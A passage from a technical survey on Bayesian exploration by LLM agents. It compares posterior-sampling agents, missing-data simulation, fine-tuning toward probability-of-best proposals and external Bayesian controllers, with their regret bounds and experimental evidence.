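Theorem 5.10 did not apply to RAFA, mainly because no step in the program drew an environment from a posterior. A developer can add such a step in several ways, which differ in how much of the work the LLM still does.

| Change | No longer assumed | Still assumed | Test to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LLM calls update the posterior, draw from it and act on the draw | One call does all of this unprompted | Each call does its own job accurately | Compare the draws with the exact posterior |
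| A model simulates the missing results, and a program picks the arm with the best average | The model can sample from a distribution it has stated | Predictions are accurate for every arm, and new tasks resemble the test data | Measure prediction loss on complete records of arms |
| Fine-tuning teaches the LLM to propose each option with its probability of being best | The LLM can compute the posterior | The outside statistical model is right, and training keeps up with it | Measure how far the proposals are from their target |
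| A program holds the posterior and draws from it | The LLM updates and samples correctly | The program's prior and likelihood are right | Check the program's forecasts against outcomes |

### A separate call for each step

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Dilip Arumugam and Thomas Griffiths build an agent around posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), an algorithm from 2000. The agent keeps a written summary of what it knows about the environment and how uncertain it is. Three kinds of LLM call use it:

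1. Before each episode, one call reads the summary and writes down a single plausible environment.
2. During the episode, another call chooses every action as if that environment were the real one.
3. After the episode, a third call rewrites the summary to include what happened.

PSRL has its own Bayesian regret bounds, which assume a correct prior and exact updates. Its episodes have a set length, so the agent redraws at times fixed in advance, which avoids the apparent gap in RAFA's proof. The draws are also visible, so a researcher can rank the true success rate among the drawn rates, as simulation-based calibration requires.

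Arumugam and Griffiths tested the agent with GPT-4o on the five-armed bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had used, and stated a uniform prior in the prompt. The update call kept count of successes and failures without explicit instructions, and the action call usually picked the arm with the highest drawn rate. The draw was the weak point, because even at temperature 1 the drawn rates in many trials favoured whichever arm had the most successes so far, which made the agent nearly greedy. At temperature 1.2 the agent explored more like Thompson sampling, and its regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of exact Thompson sampling.

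That comparison had only 20 trials of the LLM agent, and lower regret isn't evidence of a closer match. A direct test would measure the spread of the draws. In the running example, if the draws had the right averages but half the right spread, the agent would pick arm A about 88% of the time instead of 71%. The spread also has to shrink as data arrive, from a standard deviation of 0.18 under Beta(4, 2) to 0.06 under Beta(40, 20), and there is no reason to expect one temperature to produce both. It may be better to put a random number in the prompt, since Gu and colleagues found that models can turn one into a correct draw.

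In a customer service task, the part that failed was the prior. The agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem, and GPT-4o supplied the prior as a list of possible causes with probabilities. Sometimes the true cause wasn't on the list. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so no evidence could have added it. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the list included the true cause, with GPT-4o still choosing its probability, the agent did far better than the other LLM agents. This remedy isn't available in a real deployment, but the agent could reserve some probability for "none of these".

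RiverSwim is a chain of states in which the agent can swim downstream to a tiny reward or struggle upstream to a large one. With three states, GPT-4o couldn't keep the summary accurate. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, brought regret down to about the level of ordinary PSRL, but its planning failed on a longer river. Models stronger than these two from 2024 may well handle longer rivers, but someone would have to test the update and the planning again.

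The agent also beat the other LLM agents at guessing a three-digit combination and at Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word from clues about its letters. None of its prompts told it to explore. These results are limited evidence of accurate sampling, because each clue only rules out some answers. Under a uniform prior, the agent can do well by guessing any answer that fits all the clues, and favoring some of those answers over others hurts its performance little.

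### Simulating the missing results

An agent can also draw from a posterior by simulating long runs of results for each arm, as described earlier, without ever having to describe its uncertainty. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, imagine a table with a row for each arm and a column for each round. Each cell contains the result that the arm would give in that round. The agent has seen one cell for each past round, and chooses its next action as follows:

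1. Copy the real results into an empty table.
2. Predict one missing result for an arm, draw a result from that prediction and write it in. Continue until the arm's row is full, using the earlier entries to predict the later ones.
3. Fill in the other rows in the same way, and pick the arm with the highest average.
4. Throw away the simulated results and record only the real one.

If the predictions are correct, the completed table has the same distribution as the real one, given the history. The chance that an arm has the highest average in the completed table then equals its probability of being best, so the matching identity holds. A program can draw each result using the model's predicted probability, so the model doesn't have to produce any randomness.

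The simulation has to be long. In the first section's example, where the data had settled the two arms' success rates at 2/3 and 1/2, the agent that imagined one result per arm still picked the worse arm 42% of the time. With ten results per arm, this falls to about 22%, and with a hundred to about 0.8%.

Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, explain the problem with two coins. Coin A is fair, while coin B always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. The next toss of either coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so a single prediction can't distinguish the uncertainty about B, which one toss would remove, from the uncertainty about A, which would remain after any number of tosses. If the aim is to get heads and coin B has just shown heads, an agent that simulates long sequences will choose B every time.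 An agent that simulates one toss per coin will choose A a quarter of the time, because A's simulated toss is heads half the time and the agent breaks the tie at random. In the paper's bandit experiments, simulating several steps consistently beat simulating one.

This is a problem for prompted LLMs, because the models Falck and colleagues tested drifted most on long simulations. Training a model to be exchangeable might help, because its long simulations would then be draws from a posterior. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) tests shuffling the training data, penalising order effects during training, and changing the attention mask, which controls which earlier items a transformer can use for each prediction. Changing the mask worked best, giving more accurate posteriors with 41 times fewer parameters.

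Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, later found that masks of this kind make predictions independent of the order of earlier results but don't guarantee the martingale property, so the model may still not be exchangeable. In their synthetic tests, these masks also did worse than the standard one. A developer who adopts such an architecture should therefore still run the martingale test.

### A regret bound from prediction loss

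The simulation method has a regret bound that doesn't require the model to be exchangeable or to have a posterior at all. Take the model's total log loss on T results from one arm, subtract the loss of a perfect forecaster who knows the true process, and average over arms. Call this excess loss δ. Cai and colleagues state their bound per round, and multiplying it by T gives

Bayesian regret over T rounds ≤ √(K × ln K × T / 2) + T × √(K × δ / 2)

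The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the real arms are independent of one another, and that each arm's real results are exchangeable. The proof is short:

1. Treat the model as an imaginary environment, in which each pull gives a result drawn from the model's prediction.
2. In that environment the model's predictions are correct by definition, so the agent is an exact posterior sampler. Russo and Van Roy's argument gives the first term.
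3. The KL divergence between the real and imaginary tables is K × δ. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on how much average regret can differ between the two environments, which is the second term.

Because this argument compares whole environments, it avoids adding up errors along the wrong histories. It also needs no counterpart to κ, the coefficient in RAFA's bound that compares errors on visited and unvisited states, because the loss covers all T results for every arm, including arms the agent would rarely pull.

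The bound is much less sensitive to a slightly wrong prior than the one by Simchowitz and colleagues. For the prior Beta(1.01, 1), its extra term is only 0.7 over 100 rounds, even if both arms have the wrong prior, compared with 73 for theirs. But the bound is uninformative for an agent with a very wrong prior. For Beta(1, 9), the KL divergence from the uniform prior is 5.8 nats, and the extra term exceeds the largest possible regret.

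For two arms and 1,000 rounds, the first term is 26.3 and the second is 1,000 × √δ. The bound is below the coin-tosser's loss of 167 only if δ is below about 0.02 nats for the whole sequence of 1,000 results. The smaller Qwen2.5 model had an excess loss of 0.020 bits, or 0.014 nats, on a single result after 256 examples, so two such results would exceed this limit. A model that predicts coins about as well as this one would need much more training before the bound became useful.

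Prediction loss can be measured with relatively few samples in a simulated bandit, where an exact-Bayes baseline provides the perfect forecaster's loss. Roughly 1,600 sequences would measure an excess of 0.02 nats with a standard error of 0.005, whereas checking action frequencies to a useful accuracy could take hundreds of thousands of calls at one history. With real data, nobody knows the perfect forecaster's loss. A developer can tell which of two models predicts better, but not how close either is to the best possible, so the size of the second term remains unknown.

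This approach is most useful when the model has information about the arms before the first pull, such as news headlines. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 visitors, and the headlines leave only 20 articles with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the best. For an exact posterior sampler, a second theorem by Cai and colleagues lowers the bound from about 5,900 lost clicks to about 1,800. But the extra term for prediction errors also grows with the number of arms. With 1,000 arms, an excess loss of 0.02 nats per arm is enough to make the bound useless. If the model underestimates an article's chance of being the best, the agent will rarely show it and may never collect the clicks that would correct the mistake.

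In a synthetic test with ten arms and 500 repetitions, a trained network using this method had almost the same regret as exact Thompson sampling. On data built from about 11,000 news articles, a network that included the small language model DistilBERT also had low regret, and its stated uncertainty was accurate. Both used 500 simulated results per arm instead of filling in the whole table, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. The networks also received past results as summary statistics, so the order of those results couldn't affect their predictions. Cai and colleagues list prompting an LLM as another way to get predictions, but these experiments give little evidence of how well that would work. A follow-up, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), extends the regret bound to problems where new information arrives before each choice.

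### Training the LLM to sample

ToSFiT, the fine-tuning method of Menet and colleagues, leaves the posterior to a Gaussian model outside the LLM. It starts with a batch of the LLM's own suggestions and fits the Gaussian model to the rewards they earn. It then repeatedly fine-tunes the LLM towards the options that this model favours, tests some new suggestions and updates the Gaussian model. The aim of the fine-tuning is to maximise

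V(π) = Σₓ π(x) × [ μ(x) + σ(x) × √(−2 ln π(x)) ]

where π(x) is the probability that the LLM proposes option x, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the posterior mean and standard deviation of its reward. The square root is a bonus for uncertain options that the LLM rarely proposes. The best possible π is close to the probability of being best, though not identical to it. Their theorem is

Bayesian regret ≤ √(C × H × T × γ) + Σₜ E[shortfall of V in round t]

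where C depends on the noise in the rewards, H is the average entropy of the proposals, and γ is the most that T observations could reveal about the rewards. The shortfall is the largest possible value of V minus the value that the LLM achieves.

Suppose two options have the same mean and the same standard deviation σ. Proposing each half the time gives no shortfall. Proposing one of them 90% of the time gives a shortfall of 0.55σ per round, and always proposing the same one gives 1.18σ. The shortfall from a given imbalance therefore shrinks as the data reduce σ, so late in a run the theorem is less strict about imbalance than the Hellinger bound in the previous section.

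Measuring the shortfall directly requires computing the target probability of every option. That is easy for a hundred options but infeasible for proteins, because there are more possible sequences of 100 amino acids than atoms in the observable universe. By the standard of the four verdicts, the added term is therefore untested on the problems the method is meant for. A developer could measure the shortfall on a small list of options, but would have to assume that training works equally well on the full problem.

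Menet and colleagues tested ToSFiT on improving answers to customer questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. They report that it needed fewer evaluations and less computation than the alternatives, which included reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. The results are good evidence for the method, but they don't show that the bound describes these runs, because the reward function in each task was fixed, not drawn from the Gaussian prior that the theorem averages over.

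Fine-tuning can also target the updates directly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues published one such method, Bayesian teaching, in *Nature Communications* in 2026, and Filbry and colleagues describe it as a way to force Bayesian updates in sequential tasks. Whether a model trained to imitate a Bayesian also explores depends on what it imitates. In the running example, a model that copies the Bayesian's forecasts learns to output 2/3 and 1/2. A model that copies the Bayesian's best guess about which arm is better learns to pick A every time, like the greedy agent. Only a model that copies the Bayesian's random draws, or is trained to predict the arm that is actually best, as the decision-pretrained transformer is, learns to pick A 5/7 of the time. After any such training, a researcher should repeat both the comparison with an exact baseline and the frequency test, preferably on tasks with a different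 prior from the training tasks.

### Keeping the posterior outside the LLM

A more drastic change is to stop asking the LLM for a posterior. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Bayesian part of an agent should be a separate controller, a program that decides which model or tool to call and when to stop. The LLMs supply evidence and needn't be Bayesian.

In one of their examples, the controller tracks a single unknown, whether a piece of code will pass all its tests. Suppose the probability that it will starts at 1/2. A reviewing LLM approves 80% of code that passes and 30% of code that fails, so its approval multiplies the odds by 8/3 and raises the probability to 73%. The controller can estimate those two percentages from past cases, which is much easier than testing whether an LLM has coherent beliefs about software.

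Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may be wrong and that repeated calls can give correlated evidence. If the controller asks the same LLM again and it just repeats its approval, the probability should stay at 73%, but a controller that treats the replies as independent will raise it to 88%. This is the same double-counting fault, but in the program instead of the model. One of their remedies is to give each reply less weight. Halving the weight gives exactly 73% in this case, but it would make the controller too cautious if the replies were independent.

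A Bayesian controller isn't necessarily a posterior sampler either. Papamarkou and colleagues want it to maximise expected utility, and to gather information when the information's expected value exceeds the loss from gathering it. In the bandit where arm A is known to give a reward 60% of the time and arm B is untried, one pull of B gives up 0.1 in expected reward. The pull has a 1/2 chance of raising B's estimated reward rate to 2/3, which would add 0.067 to the expected reward in every later round. It is worthwhile if more than three rounds remain after it, and in that case the controller tries B, which the greedy agent never does.

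If A succeeds 70% of the time, however, a single success on B isn't enough to change the decision. A controller that values one pull at a time will never try B, although B is better in 30% of cases. Its average loss over 1,000 rounds is 45, compared with a bound of 24.7 for posterior sampling. To get Russo and Van Roy's guarantee, the controller has to draw a success rate from its posterior and act on it. This takes one line of code, which anyone can check for.

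### Do reasoning models still need a controller?

Filbry and colleagues question whether strict controllers such as BED-LLM are still necessary, since recent models compute posteriors accurately when they can reason and run code, and did well at 20 Questions without a controller. Their evidence weakens one argument for external control. Papamarkou and colleagues had argued for keeping Bayesian updating out of the LLM, citing failures found by Falck and colleagues, but those failures came from models of 2023 and earlier.

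The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Papamarkou and colleagues say their case doesn't depend on LLMs being bad at Bayesian inference, and accept that prompting may be enough for short, low-stakes tasks. They expect a controller to matter more over long tasks, where uncertainty builds up and sources of evidence become correlated. Filbry and colleagues would loosen the controller but keep an explicit record of the agent's beliefs, so that those beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

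If someone only wants good average performance, Filbry and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least on tasks like theirs. But good average performance doesn't provide a regret guarantee. A model that computes every posterior correctly may still choose greedily, and its accuracy on past histories doesn't guarantee accuracy on the next one. A program that keeps counts and draws from a Beta distribution applies the same procedure to every history, so its updating and sampling need checking only once.

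But most tasks don't come with counts and a known likelihood, and an LLM is most useful for turning a messy problem into a probability model. One compromise is to have the LLM write the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro did something close to this when it wrote its own simulation for the hard version of ProteinWorld, although the prompt specified the prior and the likelihood. The LLM would write the model once, before the run begins, and the program would then do all the updating and drawing. This method still assumes that the written prior and likelihood are right, which a researcher can test by comparing the program's forecasts with real results, including results from options the agent would not have chosen.
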